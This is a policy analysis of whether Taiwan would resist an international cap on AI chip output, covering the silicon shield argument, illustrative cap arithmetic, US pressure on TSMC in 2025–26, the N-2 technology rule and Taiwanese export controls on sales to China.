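4. Taiwan's government believes the previous two steps and thinks the loss of protection outweighs whatever it gains from slower AI development.

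Taipei therefore refuses.

The argument depends on whether Taiwan's leaders believe in the silicon shield, whether or not it exists. Officials' use of the idea varies a good deal, and the better of the two available polls found the public about evenly split. But Taiwan's government would not have to be sure the shield works to oppose a cap, because even a small increase in the chance of an invasion might outweigh almost any benefit it expected from one.

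Step 1 is close to true by definition if the cap is low enough to matter. Step 2 needs the most care, because output and dependence don't always change together. Step 3 rests on disputed evidence about deterrence and American policy.

Taiwan could object to a cap for two other reasons, even if the cap did not reduce its output. Foreign inspectors would work inside factories that the Taiwanese regard as both a national secret and a national symbol. The rules might also come from a council that includes Beijing but not Taipei, and Taiwan would then need other countries' permission to keep producing chips.

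### An illustrative cap

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world makes 100 units of AI chips a year, 90 of them in Taiwan, and an agreement cuts the total to 60. Taiwan's loss depends on how negotiators divide the 60. The last column shows how much the price of a chip would have to rise under the cap for a complete halt in Taiwanese production to destroy as much value each year as it would have without the cap.

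| How the total is divided | Taiwan's output | Taiwan's share | Price rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 90 | 90% | none |
| Every producer cuts by the same proportion | 54 | 90% | 67% |
| Producers elsewhere keep their 10 units | 50 | 83% | 80% |
| Half the quota goes to plants in the United States | at most 30 | at most 50% | at least 200% |

With equal cuts, a war would stop the production of 54 units instead of 90. At the old price of 1 per unit, the value lost falls from 90 to 54. The price would have to rise by two-thirds, to about 1.67 (90 ÷ 54), to bring the loss back to 90.

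Negotiators might let other producers keep their output because 10 units seem too few to fight over. If half the quota went to American plants instead, TSMC could lose far less than Taiwan because it might own many of those plants.

### Testing the argument

Scarcity might raise prices enough to offset the lost volume. How much prices rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. In the example, world supply falls by 40 percent. If the elasticity is 1, the price rises by two-thirds and the value of sales stays the same. If buyers are less sensitive, with an elasticity of 0.5, the price almost triples and the value of sales rises by 67 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 29 percent and the value of sales falls by 23 percent. These figures assume that the elasticity is constant and that nothing else changes.

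Demand already exceeds supply, so a cap in today's market would probably raise prices sharply. But the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban the largest training runs, and companies that could no longer run them would want fewer chips.

Buyers would also lose more than the price of the chips. A cap would tend to remove the least valuable uses of AI chips first, because the buyers who need them most would outbid the others. The 54 units that Taiwan still made would go to hospitals, armed forces, banks or whoever else valued them most. Losing those units would hurt nearly as much as losing the full output would have before the cap, so the harm from a war might fall by much less than 40 percent even if prices did not move.

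Taiwan's importance also rests on chips outside the cap. At constant prices, a 40 percent cut in AI accelerators would have removed only about 7 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or about 23 percent if the cut had covered the company's whole high-performance computing category. Either way, makers of phones, computers and many other products would still have needed Taiwan's chips. Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so TSMC could use some of the idle lines for other products. This counterargument will weaken over time if AI takes as large a share of TSMC's business as the company expects.

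The draft agreement might even strengthen the part of the shield that rests on China's need for Taiwanese chips. Sales of AI chips between members would normally win approval, so Chinese companies might regain access to Taiwanese chips that American rules now keep from them. Beijing would then have more to lose in a war. This assumes that members would treat Taiwan as one of them, and that China would not use its council seat to protect its own chipmakers.

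Equal cuts would also leave some fabs outside Taiwan idle, which favours the argument. In the example, producers elsewhere would make 6 units with factories that could make 10. If a war stopped Taiwanese production, they could return to 10 without breaching the cap, and the world would lose 50 units instead of 54. The price would then have to rise by 80 percent, not 67, to keep the loss in value the same. The effect is small because so little capacity lies outside Taiwan, and the extra supply would come late because chips take months to make. The spare capacity could also disappear, since the cap in the draft is meant to prevent it and negotiators might insist on closing idle lines.

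The harder problem is that governments that signed a cap would have decided that the world was better off with fewer AI chips. If war then destroyed Taiwan's fabs, they would lose the chips they had chosen to allow, but they would no longer count the missing growth in chip output as a loss. Some officials might be relieved. Higher prices would not make up for this, because a government can want fewer chips even when each one is very expensive. An American president who thought AI was advancing too fast might be less willing to risk a war with China to keep AI chips coming.

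A government that feared AI would still care who controlled the chip factories. Scher and colleagues worry about a country leaving the agreement with enough capacity to race ahead, and China would be an obvious candidate if it had captured TSMC's factories in working order. That could give Washington a stronger motive to keep them out of Chinese hands, but Washington could do this by disabling the factories, without defending the people around them.

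Some analysts also think that AI makes Taiwan a more tempting target, and for them a cap might make the island safer.

Lower output therefore seems unlikely to reduce dependence on Taiwan if every producer cuts in proportion. It is much more likely to do so if the cap moves production abroad or comes with a real drop in how much governments want AI chips. Taiwanese officials could reasonably accept one cap and see another as a danger to the country, even if both allow the same world total.

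### Money as a reason to refuse

Taipei might also refuse a cap simply because it would be expensive. TSMC has committed to new plants because it expects growth, and shareholders, suppliers, workers and the tax authorities would all lose if those plants stood empty. Any government with a chip industry as large as Taiwan's would object, even without a hostile neighbour.

There is a little direct evidence for this motive. In June 2026, when Taiwan was considering limits on AI chip sales to China, The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that leaders in Taipei had expressed discomfort about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. The newspaper may have added the link to the stock market itself, and the proposal would have limited who could buy the chips rather than how many Taiwan made. Still, the report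 shows that Taiwanese leaders can be reluctant to restrict the chip industry for reasons other than fear of losing the shield.

Taiwanese officials' public statements about a cap would be poor evidence of their motives, and how they bargained over it would be better evidence. National survival sounds better than profit, so a government that mainly wanted to protect TSMC's earnings would also have reason to talk about security. The two motives also overlap, because chip revenue helps pay for weapons.

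Offering compensation would be one way to test whether Taiwan resists limits mainly for money or for security. Other governments could offer to pay Taiwan for its lost sales, as the United States once paid farmers to grow less. If money were the main concern, a large enough payment should bring agreement. If Taipei turned down full compensation but became interested when Washington firmly promised to defend Taiwan, security would be the better explanation. Taipei might also want both, and it might doubt that either promise would last.

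Taiwan's position on how to divide the quota would also help show whether it cared more about revenue or the shield. TSMC earns money from its plants in Arizona, so a negotiator who cared mostly about the company's revenue might let part of Taiwan's quota go there in exchange for something to replace the lost jobs and taxes. One who cared about the shield would fight hardest over Taiwan's share and might accept a deeper cut in world output to protect it. At the same price per unit, a government interested only in revenue would rather make 60 units out of a world total of 100 than 54 out of 60, while one that wanted Taiwan to be hard to replace might choose the 54.

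If Nvidia kept most of the increase in chip prices, TSMC would be no richer, but the silicon shield would hardly weaken, because American companies would still face a very large loss if Taiwan fell. Complaints from Taipei about how designers and manufacturers shared the extra income would therefore suggest that it was concerned about revenue rather than the shield.

South Korea would make a useful comparison. Two of the three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean and would lose sales under a cap. But South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and depends much less on chips for its safety. If Seoul objected as strongly as Taipei, relative to the revenue each stood to lose, lost revenue might be enough to explain both responses. Stronger resistance from Taipei would suggest that something besides revenue was involved.

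Taiwan might resist limits on chip output for reasons other than the silicon shield. It would have good reason to reject a council that gave Beijing a veto over its factories even if nobody on the island believed that chips deterred an attack. To find out whether the shield was the obstacle, negotiators would have to offer Taipei the same limit under a body that gave China no power over Taiwanese fabs, and see whether it still refused.

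## American pressure to move chip production out of Taiwan, 2025–26

TSMC was building in the United States before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. It announced a $12 billion Arizona fab in 2020, its first in the state, and by April 2024 the plan had grown to three fabs and $65 billion, according to TSMC. Joe Biden's government encouraged the project with up to $6.6 billion in subsidies. Trump instead threatened tariffs, and his officials asked for a share of production, initially 50 percent and later 40 percent. Taiwan's government rejected both figures but let construction in Arizona go ahead.

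### Another $100 billion in March 2025

On 3 March 2025, with C.C. Wei beside him at the White House, Trump announced that TSMC would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, bringing the total to $165 billion. The plan now covered six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

The KMT attacked the government within a day. Its chief whip, Fu Kun-chi, asked what would become of Taiwan's security if TSMC turned into an "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company", according to Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries*. Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused Lai of "selling" TSMC to Trump and called the deal a major national security crisis. Another KMT legislator, Ko Ju-chun, wanted the government to reveal how the two sides negotiated it. The government is TSMC's largest shareholder and can block large investments abroad,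 so it could not easily present the decision as purely private.

Wei flew home and held a press conference with Lai, where the message was that TSMC's most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan. The government had sounded more relaxed in January, when J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, called a limit that kept plants abroad two generations behind "old-time rules" and said companies should make their own decisions, the Taipei Times reported. On 12 March Liu Chin-ching, head of the National Development Council, told legislators that TSMC's new American investment would have to stay one generation behind for reasons of national security, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). The opposition's attack may well have caused the change in tone, though the investment had also become much larger.

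Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator at the Hudson Institute, told NPR that Taipei saw the $100 billion investment as an insurance policy. In his view, the shield cannot exist without American security commitments, so Taiwan should make advanced chips in the United States but keep the newest generation at home as leverage. Fu and Ma also wanted to protect the shield, but they thought the investment gave it away.

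### The 50-50 proposal

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told NewsNation that Washington wanted a 50-50 split with Taiwan in making chips. He argued that this would make Taiwan safer, because if the United States got nearly all its advanced chips from the island, it might be unable to obtain the chips it needed to defend Taiwan in a war. Believers in the silicon shield usually argue the reverse, that dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island. Whether moving production weakens America's reason to defend Taiwan is disputed, but Lutnick was asking Taipei to give up a dependence that many Taiwanese value.

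The American proposal for a 50-50 split was unclear. The phrase suggests half of the chips Taiwan was making, but Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025) described a smaller request, for the United States to make half of the chips it needs.

Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's lead trade negotiator, rejected the idea on 1 October. She said that it had come from Washington, that the latest round of talks had not dealt with it, and that "we will not agree to such a condition". Taiwan wanted to talk about Section 232 tariffs, which the United States can impose on imports for national security reasons. Washington was investigating whether to apply them to chips.

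Eric Chu, then chairman of the KMT, was harsher. He called the proposal plunder and said nobody should be allowed to weaken Taiwan's silicon shield. The two parties had spent the spring accusing each other over TSMC, but neither would accept a fixed split.

Some people in Taiwan also asked what the island would get in return. TaiwanPlus' *Is '50-50' the Price of US Protection?* (2025), a discussion programme recorded the day after Cheng's refusal, asked whether there would be a security guarantee.

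### The January 2026 deal

On 15 January 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on trade and investment. They used the two offices that stand in for embassies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* sets out the main terms:

- Taiwanese companies would make new direct investments of at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan's government would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment by Taiwanese companies. With a credit guarantee, a government promises lenders that it will cover losses if a borrower does not repay, so the $250 billion is not money that Taiwan has to spend at the start.
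- The United States would charge no more than 15 percent under its "reciprocal" tariff, the general duty that Trump had placed on imports. The rate for Taiwan had been 20 percent.
- Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States would get favourable treatment under any future Section 232 duties on chips.

The last term sets a quota for duty-free imports. While a company is building new American capacity, it can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the Section 232 duty, and it pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the plant is complete, the quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

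Suppose a Taiwanese company is building an American fab with a planned capacity of 100,000 wafers a year. During construction, it can import chips from 250,000 wafers a year duty-free. When the fab opens, that allowance falls to 150,000. If the fab runs at full capacity, its 100,000 wafers make up the difference, so the company can still supply American customers with chips from 250,000 wafers a year without paying the duty. The fact sheet does not define capacity, so this example assumes it is measured in wafers.

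That is 40 percent of the total, the same share Lutnick was publicly requesting. The department gave no reason for choosing 2.5 and 1.5, so the match could be a coincidence. But a company that used its whole allowance and had no other American plants would reach exactly 40 percent.

The quota doesn't limit how many chips Taiwan makes. A company could sell more to other countries, or pay the duty and keep exporting to the United States. It could also plan a second American fab of the same size, which would add another 250,000 wafers to its allowance during construction. But the rule gives chipmakers a reason to keep building in America, because their allowance shrinks whenever they finish a plant without starting another.

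Cheng told reporters in Washington that the deal was "not an industrial relocation" but an extension and expansion of Taiwan's technology industry, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). In February the two sides followed it with a broader trade agreement, which Taiwan's government had to submit to the legislature. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lists about $85 billion of American gas, oil, aircraft and power equipment that Taiwan plans to buy by 2029.

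Neither fact sheet contains an American promise to defend Taiwan. Taipei may have hoped to gain goodwill, as Hsu suggested, but the written terms gave it lower tariffs. This counts somewhat against the idea that Taiwan treats every part of its chip industry as a matter of survival. A government that did would have held out for a security commitment, or at least struggled to explain why it settled for less. However, Cheng and her colleagues did not think they were giving away the part of the industry that mattered.

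### The 40 percent goal

After the January deal, Lutnick told CNBC that he aimed to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to the United States. He said tariffs would probably rise to 100 percent if that did not happen. In early February he described the goal differently, as a 40 percent American share of leading-edge chipmaking by the end of Trump's term. He called it illogical to have all the manufacturing "80 miles from China", according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent*. The administration has also spoken of meeting 40 percent of American chip demand with domestic production.

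These are very different requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world makes 100 advanced chips, Taiwan makes 90 of them and American customers need 40. Moving 40 percent of Taiwan's production would mean moving 36 chips. The United States would have to make 40 chips to supply 40 percent of the world market, but only 16 to cover 40 percent of American demand.

In a television interview that aired on 8 February, Cheng rejected the most demanding version of the US request, saying she had told the Americans "very clearly" that moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip production was "impossible". Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026) reports that she attributed Taiwan's share of advanced production, which she put at almost 90 percent, to an ecosystem of companies and skills that had taken decades to develop and that nobody could simply move. She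 said the newest research and manufacturing had to happen in Taiwan first because that ecosystem was there, and companies would expand abroad only after they had built factories at home and confirmed that they could mass-produce.

She ruled out relocating Taiwan's science parks, the industrial districts where its chipmakers cluster, but offered to help the United States develop similar ones. She said Taiwan could not divide up its existing capacity but could expand in America. She also expected capacity in Taiwan to keep growing and to stay far larger than Taiwanese investment in any other country.

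Cheng's answer leaves room for compromise. She refused to move 40 percent of Taiwan's existing chip production, but she did not rule out the United States reaching a 40 percent share by adding new plants. Her government had already agreed to help finance such plants.

### From July to December 2026

On 1 July 2026 Trump said that TSMC would double the size of its Arizona project and that America's share of chipmaking would reach 50 percent. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin responded the next day by citing TSMC's 16 plants in Taiwan, according to TechNews 科技新報's *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

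That same day Kung's ministry approved TSMC's request to put another $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit*, 2026). The money was for a fab and an advanced packaging plant (Han, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, 2026).

Two weeks later Wei announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, raising the total to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presented it as a result of the January deal, while TSMC attributed it to strong demand from American customers. Both explanations could be right. American customers accounted for about 77 percent of TSMC's revenue by November, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州*, so the company had commercial reasons to build near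 them even without the tariff threat. The cabinet repeated its promise that the newest technology would stay in Taiwan.

On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. Trump told the audience that the company had added another $100 billion, bringing the total to $365 billion. Wei had joked earlier that he had to add $100 billion every time he saw the president. When Lutnick used the older total in his speech, Trump corrected him, according to 黃 (2026), in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*.

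TSMC then told Reuters that its commitment was still $265 billion, because the $100 billion in Wei's speech was the sum he had announced in July. 凤凰网科技's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026) reported that a White House official stood by the $365 billion figure. The completed and planned sites would comprise 12 fabs and packaging plants, plus a research centre. TSMC has also applied for property tax relief in Texas, where it might build a fab for 2-nanometre or newer chips.

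The confusion over the $100 billion figure is a reason to be careful with all of these investment totals. They cover many years and are a poor guide to how many chips the plants will produce. They also suit both governments, because Trump can announce a very large number and Taipei can agree to it without promising that the United States will make any particular share of the world's chips.

### The N-2 rule and its legal basis

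TSMC names its N4, N3 and N2 processes after nanometres and the later A16 and A14 after ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A16 is a 1.6-nanometre process. In the N-2 rule, N instead stands for the newest generation in use in Taiwan. A looser N-1 rule would let a plant abroad use the generation just before that one.

The legal basis is Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act, which the legislature amended in April 2025. Before then, companies generally needed approval only for foreign investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million). The amended article also covers investments in certain countries, industries or technologies if they could harm national security or economic development, the Taipei Times reported. The president promulgated the amendments on 7 May 2025, according to the legislative history in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025).

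The amendment's wording is general, and the government left the details for later. Heise online's *Now official* reported that when the amendment passed, Premier Cho Jung-tai said the government would use it to apply an N-1 rule to TSMC. At the end of 2025, Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council, described the stricter N-2 approach. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* treats N-2 as a new framework that replaces N-1, while Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025) calls it a proposal the government was still evaluating.

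Within a year, officials dismissed a two-generation limit as outdated, announced a one-generation limit and then returned to two. The government can change the limit without passing a new law, which is useful when negotiating with Washington. The KMT's plan to write stricter controls into law would take away some of that freedom.

### Whether Arizona's schedule fits the rule

Which processes qualify for export depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's A16 process falls between its 2-nanometre process, N2, which has been in volume production in Taiwan since the end of 2025, and A14, which it plans to produce in volume in 2028. If A16 counts as a separate generation rather than an improved version of N2, newer processes can qualify for export.

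Lin's example leaves unclear how many generations behind an exported process must be. He said that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home, only its 1.6-nanometre process could go abroad. The 1.6-nanometre process would be one generation behind a 1.4-nanometre process, but it could be two behind a 1.2-nanometre process if 1.4 counts as the generation between them.

The table compares Arizona's schedule with the processes TSMC expects to have in Taiwan. The dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the plans for the fourth and fifth fabs come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*.

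| Arizona fab | Process | Volume production in Arizona | Newest process in Taiwan by then | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Since late 2024 | N3 | One at the start, two since N2 arrived |
| Second | N3 | Second half of 2027 | N2 or A16 | One, or two if A16 counts separately |
| Third | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade | A14, if production starts after 2028 begins as planned | N2: one, or two if A16 counts separately. A16: one |
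| Fourth | N2 and A16 | No date announced | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fifth | A14 planned | No date announced | Unknown | Unknown |

Arizona's schedule fits an N-1 rule well if A14 arrives in Taiwan on time. It fits an N-2 rule only if officials count generations generously. Even then, A16 would be too recent unless they counted A13 or A12, two further processes Wei has announced for 2029, as a new generation. That would be hard to justify, because 三立新聞網's *台積法說／再加碼1000億美元赴美 魏哲家曝理由* describes both as extensions of A14.

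The date of the comparison also matters, because the ministry approves an investment years before the fab makes any chips. If it compared technologies on the day of approval, a planned N2 fab would look much newer than it will when it opens. Comparing them on the first day of production is more lenient toward TSMC.

In a speech in December, Trump said that TSMC's fifth Arizona fab would be the first anywhere to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). That would break both an N-1 rule and an N-2 rule. It also looks unlikely to happen, because TSMC plans volume production of A14, its 1.4-nanometre process, in 2028 and has not said when Arizona will get it. Work in Arizona is also slow. TSMC finished the building for its second fab there in 2025 but does not expect volume production until the second half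 of 2027.

The rule therefore seems to delay, but not prevent, the use of new processes in American fabs. In a February 2025 poll by the Foundation for the People, most respondents opposed letting TSMC take its 2-nanometre process to the United States. Two months later, TSMC started building an Arizona fab for that process, to open once a newer process was running in Taiwan.

### What Taipei refused and what it accepted

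Taiwan's government refused to promise the United States a fixed share of production, whether 50 or 40 percent. It would not close or move existing factories, and it insisted that the newest processes start in Taiwan. It held to these positions despite Lutnick's threat of a 100 percent tariff.

Taiwan accepted nearly all the other American demands. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion, with government guarantees for another $250 billion, and Taiwan would help build American industrial parks. It also agreed to a tariff system that rewards chipmakers for each new American plant. The economy ministry has approved large transfers of money to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary. Wang reported in *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment* that when the ministry approved funds for the second Arizona fab and a plant in Japan in 2024, it reasoned that TSMC still made its most advanced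 chips in Taiwan.

The concessions will probably reduce Taiwan's share of world chip production, although Taipei refused to name a figure. Officials seem to have been willing to accept a gradual decline as long as domestic output kept rising and the newest technology stayed in Taiwan. A fall to 70 percent was easier to defend if it resulted from companies' investment decisions than if the government had signed a promise to bring it about.

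### Security and practicality as reasons

In the talks with Washington, Cheng gave mostly practical reasons, saying that the ecosystem could not move and that new processes needed to start close to the engineers who developed them. These reasons are plausible. Darson Chiu, an economist who heads a confederation of Asian and Pacific chambers of commerce, told NPR that making chips in the United States costs much more, partly because of stronger unions and worker protections.

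Politicians speaking to a Taiwanese audience talked about security much more often. Fu and Ma did so in March 2025, and Chu did when he rejected the 50-50 split. Liu cited national security when explaining the N-1 rule, although he was speaking in the legislature, where the KMT had just accused the government of neglecting security.

The difference in audience makes Cheng's words weak evidence of her motives. She could hardly tell the Americans that Taiwan wanted to keep them dependent so that they would have to defend it. That would have sounded like a threat and supported Lutnick's complaint that the United States relied too much on the island. She might have said "impossible" whether she believed firmly in the silicon shield or cared only about efficient factories.

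If moving the newest processes were impossible or plainly unprofitable, TSMC would keep them in Taiwan without the technology rule. A legal limit is useful only if the government thinks the company might move them anyway, perhaps under enough pressure from Washington. So Taipei's resistance was not just about practicality. The rule could still have an economic motive, since a government might want to keep the best jobs and research at home without expecting them to prevent a war.

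### Why a ceiling would be harder to accept

This compromise was possible because total output could grow. Suppose the world makes 100 advanced chips, 90 in Taiwan, 5 in the United States and 5 elsewhere. The United States could reach a 40 percent share without any cut in Taiwan if its own output rose from 5 to about 63, for a world total of about 158. Cheng could then truthfully say that no production had moved. If Taiwan's output also grew, American output would have to rise even more, but neither side would need to close a fab.

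Now suppose governments cap the total at 100. For the United States to make 40, other producers would have to give up 35. If all 35 came from Taiwan, its output would fall from 90 to 55. Under the cap, each additional chip made in Arizona would mean one fewer made elsewhere, so Cheng could no longer rely on the distinction between expansion and relocation.

The plants already under construction would make this worse for Taipei. Once TSMC has spent $265 billion in Arizona, American negotiators are unlikely to agree to leave its fabs there idle while its Taiwanese fabs run. They could also use the Section 232 duties to press TSMC to fill its American plants first. The later a ceiling on output took effect, the more American capacity there would be to share the same quota.

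A ceiling on chip output that cut all producers equally would threaten Taiwan less in one respect, because it would keep its share and its technological lead, which Taipei fought hardest over in 2025 and 2026. But at home, ministers also defended the Arizona investments by promising that capacity in Taiwan would keep growing, and even an equal cut would break that promise.

To impose a ceiling on chip output, the government would also have to act differently than it did in the January deal, when it let companies decide how much to invest and supported them with guarantees. Article 22 lets it stop investments abroad but gives it no obvious power to tell TSMC how many chips to make in Taiwan. A ceiling would probably need a new law, so the legislature would have to approve it even if Taiwan did not sign it as a treaty.

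## Limits on selling chips to China

Taiwan's government has resisted limits on who may buy its chips far less than it has resisted American demands for a share of production. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, its second-largest customer, in 2020. The government has since added its own controls and promised the United States more. A government that counted on China's need for Taiwanese chips to prevent an attack would have had strong reason to oppose these limits, since they reduce sales and push China to find or build replacements.

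### TSMC and Huawei in 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, designs many of its own chips and used to have TSMC make the most advanced ones. In 2019 the United States barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. TSMC kept supplying Huawei because the chips contained too little American content to fall under the ban.

Washington closed that gap on 15 May 2020 by extending its foreign direct product rule to Huawei. The rule puts a foreign-made product under American jurisdiction if its maker used American technology, software or equipment (Ching-Fu Lin, *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, 2026). No leading chipmaker can do without American machines and design software, so the rule covered every advanced chip TSMC made.

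TSMC announced its first Arizona fab on 15 May. It took no new orders from Huawei after that day and stopped shipping to the company in mid-September, when a grace period ended.

Huawei supplied about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, or roughly $5 billion. The cutoff ended that business but did not leave TSMC's fabs idle. Because other customers wanted the capacity, TSMC's revenue still rose by about 31 percent in dollars in 2020.

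TSMC's halt in supplying Huawei is weak evidence of what Taipei would agree to, because nobody needed Taipei's agreement. If TSMC had kept supplying Huawei, Washington could have cut off the machines, spare parts and software that TSMC's fabs run on.

### How far Washington's control extends

American officials broadened the rules in 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor. Huawei had apparently obtained the chip through the Chinese designer Sophgo, and Ching-Fu Lin cites the case as one sign that companies cannot police themselves. TSMC may no longer make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

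These rules restrict sales rather than production, but Washington could use similar powers to limit quantities. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration published a rule that would have capped the computing power most countries could import in AI chips. Donald Trump's administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

Most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers, so the United States could also cut production in Taiwan more directly, without consulting Taipei, by passing a law that limits how many AI chips Nvidia and its American rivals may order. It has not tried this, but the Huawei case suggests that TSMC would comply with whatever rule it set.

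An American rule from January 2026 limits the volume of some older AI chips that exporters can sell to China. These include Nvidia's H200, which TSMC makes. Under the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would judge applications to sell these chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. In return, an exporter could send China no more than half the volume it sold to US customers. It also had to certify that its Chinese orders would not take foundry capacity from American buyers.

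If American customers buy 60 units of such a chip, China may buy up to half as many, or 30, and TSMC can make 90 for the two markets. If American purchases double to 120, China's allowance doubles to 60, and TSMC can make 180. The condition therefore limits how many chips can go to China relative to American purchases, but not how many TSMC can make.

The condition on foundry capacity comes closer to regulating Taiwanese factories, because it gives American buyers priority when production is scarce. But the exporter is the one who promises to meet the condition, and the rule gives Taiwan's government no role.

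### What Taiwan has put into law

Taiwan regulates sensitive exports under Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act. The economy ministry keeps one list of controlled goods, another of companies and organisations that need special scrutiny, and a third of restricted destinations. A chip on the list of goods can still go to China fairly freely if neither the buyer nor the country is on the other lists.

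| Taiwanese control on sales to China | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export permits for sales to Huawei and SMIC | June 2025 | In force |
| China listed as a restricted destination for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment | Before 2026 | In force |
| China listed as a restricted destination for AI servers and advanced chips | Minister confirmed the plan in October 2026 | Not in force, no start date |
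| New Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act, with heavier penalties | Legislative hearing in November 2026 | Proposed |

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's leading contract chipmaker and produces Huawei's AI chips. Taiwanese companies now need an export permit to sell to either firm, and both are on the same list as the Taliban and al-Qaeda, according to Value the Markets' *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list*. The listing changed little for TSMC, because American rules had ended its Huawei business five years earlier. It mattered more to other Taiwanese suppliers, and it added the Taiwanese government's own authority to a restriction that had come from Washington.

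Taiwan's controls still left a gap for AI chips sold to other Chinese buyers. In March 2026 Taiwan treated only Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria as restricted destinations for high-end chips, the Taipei Times reported. Lai Chung-chiang, head of the campaign group Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, said former President Ma Ying-jeou's government had taken China off the list by administrative order. He said a company that sent AI chips to China without permission risked only a fine unless prosecutors could prove it knew the chips were for developing weapons.

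The group was responding to an American indictment of three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, companies assembled servers with Nvidia chips in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and re-exported them to a firm in Southeast Asia, from which they reached China through several intermediaries. The transactions since 2024 came to more than $2.5 billion. Although American law could stop TSMC from selling to a Chinese customer, it did not give American officials the power to search a warehouse in Taiwan.

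### The stricter controls planned in 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Taipei was considering controls on AI chip sales to every customer in China, as part of its trade talks with Washington. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), which carried the report, the limit would probably apply to chips above a certain processing power, much as the American limit does. Taipei had agreed to follow the American approach in general but had not decided how far to go.

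Under the trade agreement of February 2026, Taiwan "shall promulgate additional regulatory measures" to stop the diversion of advanced chips and related equipment, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Ching-Fu Lin writes that the same article of the agreement also requires Taiwan to bring its chip export rules into line with the foreign direct product rule, extend its controls to intangible technology such as software and know-how, and consult the United States regularly on dealings with companies that Washington has blacklisted. He argues that this makes both governments responsible for enforcement, whereas the previous system relied on one firm obeying American law.

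Meanwhile, prosecutors used existing laws to make the first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers in May, for falsifying documents. In August they charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees, in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 of the servers reached China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, eight passed through Japan and Hong Kong, and the other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors sought the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants.

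Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin confirmed in October that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled exports, but he gave no starting date. Once the change takes effect, sending them to China without permission will be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung said some Taiwanese measures "will correspond to American ones" because of the commitments in the trade agreement.

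Taiwan may not have needed a new law. According to Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026), legislators at the hearing on 2 November discussed bills for an Article 13-2 that would name specific chips, materials and equipment, raise the penalties, cover shipments through third countries and confiscate illegal profits. Ching-Fu Lin, who spoke at the hearing, thought the ministry could do much of this by announcing a separate list of high-tech goods for China. An announcement would be quicker and easier to change, but it would also be easier for a later government to withdraw, as the order under Ma showed.

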